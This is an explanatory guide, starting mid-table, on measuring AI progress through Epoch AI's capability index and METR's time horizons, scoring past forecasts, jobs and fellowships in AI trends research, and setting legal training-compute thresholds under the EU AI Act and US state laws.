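| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | no score | 73% | 4 |

The easy benchmark gives A an ability of 0 and B an ability of 2. On the hard benchmark, B's log-odds are −1, so the benchmark's difficulty must be 3. C's log-odds there are 1, so C's ability is 4. A and C have no benchmark in common, yet they are on the same scale. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for A on the hard benchmark and 98% for C on the easy one.

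The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If some of the hard questions had leaked into B's training data and raised its score from 27% to 50%, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 2 instead of 3, and C's estimated ability would be 3 instead of 4. The ranking would stay the same, but the estimated gap between B and C would halve.

Zhu found signs of this problem in real data. Of the nine linking benchmarks Zhu could test, six behaved differently for older and newer models, a pattern that leaked questions could produce. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings. But under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments, removing them cut the estimated price decline by half or more. A capability index is therefore safer for ranking models than for measuring the distances between them, which growth rates depend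 on.

Some evidence suggests that Epoch AI's scale measures something real. The Rosetta Stone paper reports that estimated capabilities rose in a straight line over time, although the method uses no information about dates or compute. The top score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scored 144.6, with an overlapping interval of 142.6 to 147.3. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian statistical model, which it says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Analysts should avoid mixing scores from before and after the change.

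A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its staff gave six models real tasks from their own work in November 2026. None met the standard the staff expect of an employee, although the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the index.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in hours of human work, which most readers find easier to picture than index points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a clear goal and a result that a computer can check.

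METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt them as quickly as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

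The model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools. METR's staff check the runs for cheating and fit an S-shaped curve of success against human time. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve amounts to

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^k

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

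A model with h = 4 hours and k = 1 has 2 to 1 odds of succeeding on a 2-hour task, or a 67% chance. On a 16-hour task, its odds are 1 to 4, or 20%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches on 1-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. If k were 0.6, success would fall more gradually as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes. Neither horizon measures how long the AI itself works on a task.

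METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the estimate.

The horizon has grown exponentially, and growth has sped up. METR's first paper, in March 2025, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing 3.3-fold a year. METR (2026) released a larger task suite in January and estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023, or 6.9-fold growth a year.

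OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives later figures of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its update log lists no newer model between then and September.

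METR's test suite has too few long tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, and even the larger suite has few that the newest models fail. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is easy to estimate when the model passes most short tasks and fails most long ones. If it passes nearly everything, that length is beyond the range of the data, and one or two results can move the estimate by many hours. Harder tasks are expensive to add because METR would have to pay several professionals for a week or more to time a single one. This matters for governance because regulators are most likely to ask about the models that METR can't measure well.

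### Extrapolating a trend

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A 40-hour working week is 3.3 times as long, or 1.74 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it will reach a working week around October 2026. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it will take until early 2027. The horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in mid-2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. METR's tasks are currently too short to show which rate is right.

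The writer Benjamin Todd faced this choice in early 2025, when it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says many forecasts from that time fell halfway between the old and new trends. Progress then followed the faster trend, so most of the forecasts underestimated it.

### Scoring old forecasts

Before checking the result, the analyst should write down the exact prediction, its target date and range, and the value when the forecast was made. A forecast of 60% predicts a gain of 35 points if the current score is 25%, but only 2 points if it is 58%. Epoch AI reviewed a set of forecasts for 2025 and published the starting scores, so readers can see how much of the improvement the forecasters expected.

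| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

The forecasters did well on FrontierMath and were somewhat too cautious on OSWorld. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3%, which would have made the share 85%, so the analyst should also note which version of a result the score uses. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

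Forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a forecasting panel, and predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less. Todd expected 97% in 2030. The actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Percentage points are a poor way to measure this error, because benchmark scores follow an S-curve. Todd admits he overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. Log-odds correct for this. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano had an index score of 138.8 and got 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini had 142.0 and got 19%. The log-odds rose by about 0.99 over 3.15 index points, or 0.315 per point. At 14 index points a year, the log-odds would rise by 4.4 a year.

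At this pace, a score of 40% at the end of 2025 would rise to about 95% in nine months, almost exactly the actual 94%. The match is partly luck, since the slope comes from only two models and the calculation was made after the event. But it shows that reaching 94% required no new acceleration, because a straight line on the right scale would have predicted it.

Another useful measure of a forecast is how early or late it was. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The figure was already $100 billion in July, so the forecast was at least five months too slow. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

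Some forecasts can't be scored yet. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Todd predicted 6 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 5 to 9, and considered this on track in October. Eight more months of growth at the older doubling time would give 6.6 hours, which is within that range. The newer doubling time would give 10.9 hours, in which case Todd would have underestimated progress again.

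The outcome fell within Todd's stated range for three of his five formal forecasts, and he underestimated the pace of progress in the other two. If these were 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would still do this badly about a quarter of the time. The five questions also aren't independent, since faster AI progress pushes most of them in the same direction. Five results therefore can't show much about one person's skill. The same error across many groups is better evidence of a tendency to underestimate progress, and Todd found it among superforecasters, AI experts and the public. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

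The analyst can score a yes-or-no forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open maths problem by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem. If the analyst counts that as a yes, Todd's score is 0.93^2, or 0.86. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. AI researchers were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for such a result was about 2054.

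Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate than the benchmark forecasts. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that there hasn't been one. The typical forecast was that 4% of work tasks would be done with AI help at the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Raising every forecast because the benchmark forecasts were too low would have made the GDP and employment forecasts wrong.

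## Learning the work and getting a first post

Employers of AI trends researchers mostly want people who can do the kinds of calculation described above and explain the results clearly. Some require no particular degree, but most of the better-paid posts require research experience.

### What employers ask for

Epoch AI's 2026 job ad, *Researcher / Senior Researcher*, recruits for three teams. All applicants need strong coding skills, clear writing and the ability to make estimates from limited information. Epoch invites people to apply "regardless of background, experience, or credentials", but two of the teams require research experience. The insights team, whose work includes judging whether a company's claimed training cost is credible, wants earlier research on at least one part of AI development, such as chips, data centres or benchmarks. The benchmarking team wants earlier research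 on a quantitative or technical subject. Epoch tells applicants not to send a cover letter.

The data and trends team looks like the easiest for a newcomer to join. It requires experience with methods such as regression (fitting a line or curve to data) and bootstrapping, but treats research experience as a bonus. Relevant subjects include chip design, satellite imagery, surveys, forecasting and sell-side analysis (research that banks and brokers produce for investors). Someone who has covered semiconductor companies for a broker may therefore be a stronger candidate than a computer scientist with no experience making estimates from incomplete data.

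Epoch AI's 2025 job ad *Researcher, Consultations* is for a faster-paced role. Governments, investors and other clients send questions over Slack and get an answer within a day. They may want a quick estimate, a check on a technical claim, or a judgement on whether a new model is ahead of the trend. With so little time, the researcher has to know Epoch's earlier work well enough to reuse it.

METR selects researchers mainly through work tests. According to its *Careers* page, these can include a coding screen, take-home tasks and a paid trial of about two days in the office. The job ad *Member of Technical Staff, Research* requires applicants to "reliably notice important but subtle methodological limitations", which is hard to show on a CV. For another research post, *(Senior) RE/RS*, applicants must at least be able to quickly write a Python script that answers an important question. Researchers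 in that post also read many transcripts of AI systems at work, and a new recruit might spend the first three months improving the time-horizon measure. The staff who run tests on new models need more engineering skill. According to *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, they must be able to find faults in unfamiliar software and fix whatever is slowing it down.

Stanford's requirements are more formal. The *Indicators Economic Data Analyst* at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab needs a bachelor's degree and three years of relevant experience, or an equivalent mix, and should be good at Python and SQL, a language for querying databases. The analyst combines payroll, census and job-posting data to track AI's effects on the economy. The *AI Index Program Manager* at Stanford HAI needs an advanced degree and five years' experience, or the equivalent. This isn't a realistic first post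 because the manager handles fundraising, budgets and staff.

### Entry posts and pay

Entry-level work is usually data collection. Epoch AI's *Associate Data Analyst* post, with a deadline in April 2025, was part-time and fixed-term. Epoch's *Data Scientist (Contract)* post is similar, at 10 to 30 hours a week. Contractors read machine-learning papers for details of models, record benchmark scores, and search satellite images, building permits and company accounts. They also help with Epoch's short data analyses, so they can leave with published work to show. At 20 hours a week for 50 weeks, the pay is $30,000–40,000 a year, so many people would need a second income.

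These posts aren't always available. Epoch AI's *Join us in understanding the path of AI*, its careers page, lists the researcher post but no part-time data work, though people can submit an expression of interest. State of AI Report's *Research Assistant*, another short job, offered up to $3,000 for about 30 days of writing, making charts and checking facts for a yearly review of the field. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also has student assistant jobs on its AI indicators, open only to Stanford students.

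| Post | Advertised pay |
|---|---|
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab, student assistant | $25–29 an hour |
| Epoch AI, contract data scientist | $30–40 an hour |
| Epoch AI, part-time data analyst (2025) | $30–50 an hour |
| Epoch AI, consultations researcher (2025) | about $100,000 a year |
| Epoch AI, researcher | $100,000–160,000 a year |
| Epoch AI, senior researcher | $150,000–250,000 a year |
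| Stanford Digital Economy Lab, economic data analyst | $92,000–171,000 a year |
| Stanford HAI, AI Index program manager | $140,000–179,000 a year |
| METR, researcher | $250,000–450,000 a year |
| METR, evaluation staff | $286,000–503,000 a year |

METR's lowest salary for researchers equals the top of Epoch's range for senior researchers. METR tries to match the base salaries of leading AI companies, and it expects technical staff to work from its office in Berkeley, California, three to five days a week. Epoch's researchers can work remotely from many countries, and $100,000 buys much more in some of them than in Berkeley.

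### A three-month portfolio

None of these employers asks for a portfolio in its ad, but making one is good practice for work tests and gives an applicant specific work to cite. SPAR's *Advice for applying*, a guide for people who want to join its mentored AI safety projects, recommends that technical applicants replicate papers and that policy applicants collect writing samples. In about twelve weeks, a newcomer with a lot of free time could finish a set of scored forecasts, a small dataset, a replicated estimate and a two-page note.

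The forecasts come first because they need time to resolve. In the first week, the newcomer writes twenty yes-or-no forecasts that will resolve within eleven weeks, such as whether a new model will beat the record on a given benchmark. A forecasting site with public timestamps is a good place for them, because a reviewer will want to know that the newcomer hasn't deleted the bad ones.

A reviewer will also check whether the questions were too easy. Twenty forecasts of 95% that all come true give an excellent Brier score of 0.0025, but that shows little skill if everyone else was just as sure. The newcomer should record a rival forecast for each question, such as a prediction market's probability that day, and score both. Even then, twenty forecasts can't show much about skill. Someone who correctly gives 70% every time should see about 14 come true, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising.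 The exercise mainly shows that the newcomer can write questions with clear answers and is willing to publish the misses.

The newcomer could spend the first four weeks on the dataset, covering 40 data centres in one region. Each row needs the site's power capacity, the date and a link to the source. It also needs notes on the estimate and an accuracy grade, as in Epoch's model database. The newcomer also needs a written rule for which sites to include. This work is close to what Epoch's contractors do, and it shows care with details and judgement about sources.

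The obvious way to find errors is to check a few rows against their sources. If four of the 40 rows are wrong, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one error. Checking 20 raises the chance to 95%, so the newcomer should recheck at least half the rows before publishing, ideally with a friend who hasn't seen the original entries. A good reviewer will also look for well-known sites that are missing and for columns that mix different quantities. For example, some permits give the capacity of the backup generators and others give the power supply to the whole site, and these figures shouldn't be added together.

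In weeks five to eight, the newcomer replicates a published estimate with error bars. One option is to recalculate Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold yearly growth in training compute, using its public database and new code. A result of 4.6 would not be a successful replication, even though it is within Epoch's interval of four to six. The interval reflects uncertainty in the data, and both calculations use the same data, so they should agree almost exactly. The newcomer would have to find out whether the difference comes from the choice of models, a later version of the database or a bug.

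Once the replication matches the published numbers, the newcomer can vary one decision, such as the definition of a frontier model, and report how much the result changes. A reviewer will run the code and ask what the error bars leave out, such as errors in the compute estimates. A good replication shows that the newcomer can code and fit a regression. It's also a chance to demonstrate the ability to notice subtle limitations, which METR wants.

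The two-page note takes weeks nine and ten. It should answer one question, such as how much electricity a county's data centres will need in 2028, for a reader with a decision to make. The answer and its range come first, then the main evidence, then whatever would change the answer. The consultations post depends on this kind of writing. To test the note, the newcomer can give it to a friend outside the field, take it back, and ask the friend to recall the main number, the range and the biggest doubt. A reviewer will compare the note with the underlying data. A common fault is dropping the range, so that 400–900 megawatts in the spreadsheet becomes "about 650" in the text.

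The last two weeks are for scoring the forecasts and correcting mistakes, preferably after someone who knows the subject has read everything. AI tools can do much of the coding and drafting, and employers won't necessarily mind, since Epoch gives its staff an almost unlimited budget for them. But because of these tools, a polished portfolio proves less than it used to. The newcomer should be able to defend every choice in an interview without help, and a public list of corrections is good evidence that they checked the work themselves.

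### How competitive the fellowships are

Many people enter the field through fellowships, which pay them to do a project with a mentor for a few months. Most are about AI policy or safety in general, but some fellows go on to trends and forecasting work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists the AI Futures Project among the places that have hired its former fellows. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* pays $18,000 for three months, or $24,000 for senior fellows. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) pays $21,000 for three months in Washington, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*.

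Fellowships accept very few applicants. GovAI's receive nearly 20,000 applications a year for just over 100 places, according to its job ad *DC Chief of Staff*, and IAPS (2025) chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants. Both ratios are about one in 200, which is low even for this field. In *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) put the acceptance rate at 1–5% for programmes like theirs and typically around 3% for their own nine-week research fellowship in London.

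An applicant's own chance may differ greatly from the average. Suppose 5,000 of the IAPS applicants had almost no chance because they had little relevant experience or had written careless applications. Each of the other 600 would then have had about a 5% chance. GovAI's figure counts applications, not people, so anyone who applied to two rounds in a year may be counted twice.

Applications have also become easier to write. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that in the summer 2026 round of MATS, an AI safety fellowship, detection software flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 37% of the applicants it checked. Among applicants who answered one widely answered question, mentors ranked 5.1% of those whose answer was flagged and 9.7% of those whose answer seemed fully human. The software makes mistakes, and weaker applicants may use AI more, so this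 doesn't prove that AI-written text kept anyone out. Grove's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* describes a similar strain on research grants. If much of the growth in applications comes from people who spend ten minutes on each, the number of serious applicants has grown more slowly than the number of applications.

Applicants learn more about their chances as they pass each stage. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Among the 804 who reached the third stage, where mentors review applications, the rate was 15.7%. Between all applicants and those who reached the third stage, the rate rose from 5.4% to 12.7% on the technical governance track and from 3.8% to 8.5% on the policy track, though people could choose several tracks and may have received their offer through another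 one. At GovAI, reaching the paid work test is already a good sign. It comes after a written application, with a 20-minute reasoning test for some applicants, and before an interview with reference checks.

Applying to more projects helps, but less than simple probability suggests. At SPAR in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had the same independent chance, a person who sent eight would have succeeded about half the time. The actual rate is probably lower because mentors want similar things, so a person rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the next. People who apply to many projects may also be keener or better prepared, so the extra applications may explain only part of the rise.

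Rejection is weak evidence about ability. SPAR's mentors often have more strong applicants than places, and many are looking for a particular skill. MATS found that returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly by getting through the early stages, though those who reapplied may have been stronger to begin with. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a coding test used in selection predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. This is partly expected, because a test that helps decide who gets in leaves a group with fairly similar scores. Still, MATS's analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

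Häberli and colleagues' main application form takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor, so applying to two mentors takes at most about two hours. At two hours per application, each expected offer takes about 67 hours if the chance of success is 3%, and 400 hours if it is 0.5%. Someone without relevant experience might better spend those 400 hours on a dataset.

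## Setting and updating a legal compute threshold

Trends researchers' estimates affect the law most directly through compute thresholds. A law sets a level of training compute, and developers whose models exceed it take on extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety plan. Besides choosing the number, officials have to decide which models they want to target, whether compute is the right measure, how many models the threshold will cover, which computation counts toward it, and how to change the rule later.

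### What the law should catch

A law might cover only the most advanced models of the day, so that officials find out early what new abilities AI has. Or it might cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. At first both laws would cover nearly the same models, because only the largest models have the newest abilities. A few years later, many developers can build models with those abilities, so the second law would cover far more models than the first.

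The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this level will change as models improve. But the 10^25 FLOP threshold, above which the Act presumes a model has such capabilities, doesn't adjust automatically.

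The Commission asked outside researchers for help with this problem. After legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an internal study with two outside experts, which concluded that the subject needed more scientific work. The Centre then set up its pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies. One was on compute, and the others covered how to recognise a general-purpose model, when a modified model counts as new, how to identify high-impact capabilities, what safety benchmarks can show, and how to measure a model's reach. The experts also commented on the Commission's draft guidelines.

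Erben and colleagues, including Sevilla of Epoch AI and the compute policy specialist Lennart Heim, wrote the compute study. They advised the Commission to use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argued that a fixed level of ability would get harder to track as training methods improved, and that a regulator can examine only so many models properly. They also wrote that science alone couldn't settle where the threshold should be, and listed questions for officials to answer, including how many models they could realistically evaluate. The number of models to cover is a political decision, though trends researchers can estimate how many a given threshold will catch.

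### Why laws use compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, sets out the usual case for basing thresholds on compute. More compute generally makes a model more capable. Developers can estimate it before training starts, which gives officials time to prepare, and others can check the figure afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. At the rental price used earlier for Llama 3.1 405B ($62 million for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP), a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $16 million, which many companies could afford, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $163 million.

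The Commission prefers compute because it combines parameter count and the amount of training data in one figure, although it calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability. Parameter count alone is available in advance, but it leaves out how much data the developer used. Benchmark scores are closer to what officials care about, but they aren't available until the model exists.

### Where the numbers came from

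President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, introduced the first compute threshold to take effect. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order included no explanation for the number, but it was nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so the drafters probably meant to cover the next generation of models.

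The EU's threshold of 10^25 was low enough to include GPT-4, and Epoch AI's data showed four models above it at the end of 2023. Erben and colleagues, who were advising on the threshold, wrote only that it was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting.

There is a better record of the reasoning behind a lower threshold, which the Commission chose itself. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose, and so subject to basic duties such as documentation, if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, images or video. The Act refers to models with at least a billion parameters, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of very roughly that size, from 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ran from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and only one was below 10^23.

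The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure tenfold, partly because it decided that some models in its original sample, which universities and nonprofits had trained purely for research, weren't the kind the Act was for.

In California, Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 with the same 10^26 threshold. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and a report by Newsom's expert working group as the bill's inspirations. The EU's threshold is 10^25, and the working group pointed to the EU's law but warned against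 relying on any single metric. The 10^26 figure therefore likely came from SB 1047, which probably took it from Biden's order, issued a few months earlier.

New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold as California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois was the third state to pass a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

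| Measure | Threshold | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public disclosure, with more duties for large companies | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties, heaviest for large companies | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

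No current US federal measure appears to use a training-compute threshold. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office. The Biden administration had also put a 10^26 threshold in its AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Forecasting how many models a threshold will cover

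*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's forecast, starts with the total compute available for AI and divides it among individual models. It assumes that the total will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the historical growth of training compute, 6.3-fold, and another forecaster's estimate of 3.4-fold, which gets three times as much weight. The forecast assigns 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Each year's largest model gets between 5% and 50% of that training compute.

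The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes, in the proportions Epoch AI's database shows for 2017 to 2023. About 90% goes to models within one order of magnitude of the largest, and about 9% to models in the next order of magnitude down. The whole calculation runs 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

Suppose developers use 10^28 FLOP in a year to train the models they release, and the largest model uses 20% of it, or 2 × 10^27. Models between 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP then use 9 × 10^27 in total. If they average 7 × 10^26 each, there are about 13 of them. Models between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 use a tenth as much compute, both in total and on average, so there are about 13 of those too.

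Because each order of magnitude of compute contains roughly the same number of new models, the number above a fixed threshold depends on how far the largest model is above it. When the largest model's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that distance increases by 0.6 orders of magnitude annually, so each year more new models exceed the threshold than the year before. By contrast, the number of new models within one order of magnitude of the largest stays almost constant, at 14 to 16 a year in the median forecast.

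| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The table gives the median forecast of the running total, with 90% intervals in brackets. The paper also reports a test of the method on 2020 to 2023, in which every actual count was within its 90% interval. This is a weak test, because the method's assumptions came from data for those same years.

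Later counts are a better check. The midpoint between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33, plus 22 others that might belong on it. The list ends too early to show whether the total is on track for the forecast of 77 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's 2026 summary listed no training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Zero is at the bottom of the forecast range, though companies may have trained such models without disclosing it.

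Epoch AI's projection of around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is close to the median forecast of 24 here. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data, though, so they could share errors. The database also leaves out many less prominent models, so the median is more likely to be too low than too high.

These totals differ from the number of models a regulator will have to deal with. Some models never reach the European market, and models released there before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But companies that modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own.

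Erben and colleagues made their own forecast of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and its intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. If the 36 evaluation staff that Stan reported split the models evenly, each would have about two to evaluate if there were 77 models and about 56 if there were 2,007. An official planning a budget needs a narrower range, or a threshold that keeps the number of models above it stable.

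### What counts towards the total

The definition of training compute can determine whether the law covers a model. A developer might use 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, and 3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data that it keeps private. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Under the rule that Erben and colleagues proposed, the synthetic data wouldn't normally count, so the total would be 8 × 10^24 and the extra duties wouldn't apply.

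The Commission counts the compute used to generate training data, including data the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate data that anyone can download is exempt, since that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate data if the data is useful only to the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on the move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the training steps would miss 99.8% of the compute.

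| Question | Advice from Erben and colleagues | The Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for systemic risk | Raise it to 10^26 | 10^25, as in the Act |
| Method of estimation | Both the hardware and the parameter method, then their geometric mean | Any method accurate to within 30% |
| Private synthetic data | Leave out if reusable | Include |
| Minor techniques | No detailed tracking if they total under 20% | No such exemption |
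| First notification | When the developer commits its chips, typically 3–4 weeks before training | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold |
| Review of the threshold | Twice a year | No fixed schedule |

The Commission couldn't have raised the threshold in these guidelines, because the number is in the Act and changing it takes a separate legal procedure. The Commission's silence on 10^26 therefore doesn't mean it rejected the advice.

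Much of the technical advice appears in the guidelines. They recommend the same two estimation methods, expect developers to estimate compute before the main run, and refer to compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", a phrase also found in the study. The Commission acknowledges input from the expert pool, other experts and a public consultation. The study came out after the guidelines, so the shared wording doesn't establish who influenced whom, but the pool probably had some influence.

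The Commission's tolerance for error is probably wise, since Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in a sample of 23 models. But it makes the threshold less precise, because a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.15 × 10^25. Using the geometric mean of the two methods would reduce the error. For Llama 3.1 405B, the earlier estimates of 3.8 and 4.4 × 10^25 give a mean of 4.1 × 10^25, close to the fuller calculation that includes attention.

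California's own definition of training compute, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but doesn't mention synthetic data. A company could therefore have to report one total to the EU and use a different total for the same model to decide whether California's law applies to the company.

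### How a fixed threshold drifts

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of roughly 4.5 a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 18 months (1 / log10(4.5) = 1.53 years). Many developers will soon be able to exceed a threshold that only the largest model exceeds today, and the law will then cover models that are no longer near the frontier.

Algorithmic progress has the opposite effect. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years (10^26 / 3^2). A law with a threshold of 10^26 would not cover new models as capable as those it was written for. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a slower rate of 2.1 times a year, which would give 2.3 × 10^25, still far below the threshold.

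Updating the threshold can't correct both problems at once. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 and the largest run is 10^27. Two years later, the largest run would be about 2 × 10^28. Officials would have to raise the threshold to 2 × 10^27 to keep covering models within one order of magnitude of the largest, but lower it to 1.1 × 10^25 to keep covering the same abilities. These thresholds differ by a factor of about 180, and officials can't choose between them without settling what the law is for.

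Erben and colleagues chose to have the threshold follow the frontier. They recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would lower it only as a last resort. One reason is that society may adapt to an ability once it is common, for instance by using AI to defend against attacks. Another is that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The second reason is a good one in the EU, but it doesn't apply in California, where the definition of a frontier model depends on compute alone.

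A relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run, would follow the frontier automatically. It would also keep the number of new models it covers each year roughly constant, which suits a regulator with a fixed staff. But developers couldn't be sure in advance whether the law would cover them, because a rival's larger run could raise the threshold. Companies could influence the threshold by publishing or withholding their figures. If a regulator had relied on Epoch AI's 2026 summary, the threshold would still have depended on Grok 4, a model from July 2025.

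### Objections and alternatives

Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses while answering. A reasoning model may solve problems in an hour that it can't solve in a minute, although its training compute is the same. Fine-tuning can also add a lot of ability with little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school maths test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. They argue that these techniques work well across many subjects only if the model has had enough pre-training, so training compute is still a rough guide to which models to look at.

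They also say they would be proved wrong if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving existing ones with little additional compute, because compute thresholds would then no longer work. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Since then, the largest known training run has stayed the same for over a year while capability scores have kept rising. This is consistent with their scenario, but also with larger undisclosed runs, so the question is open.

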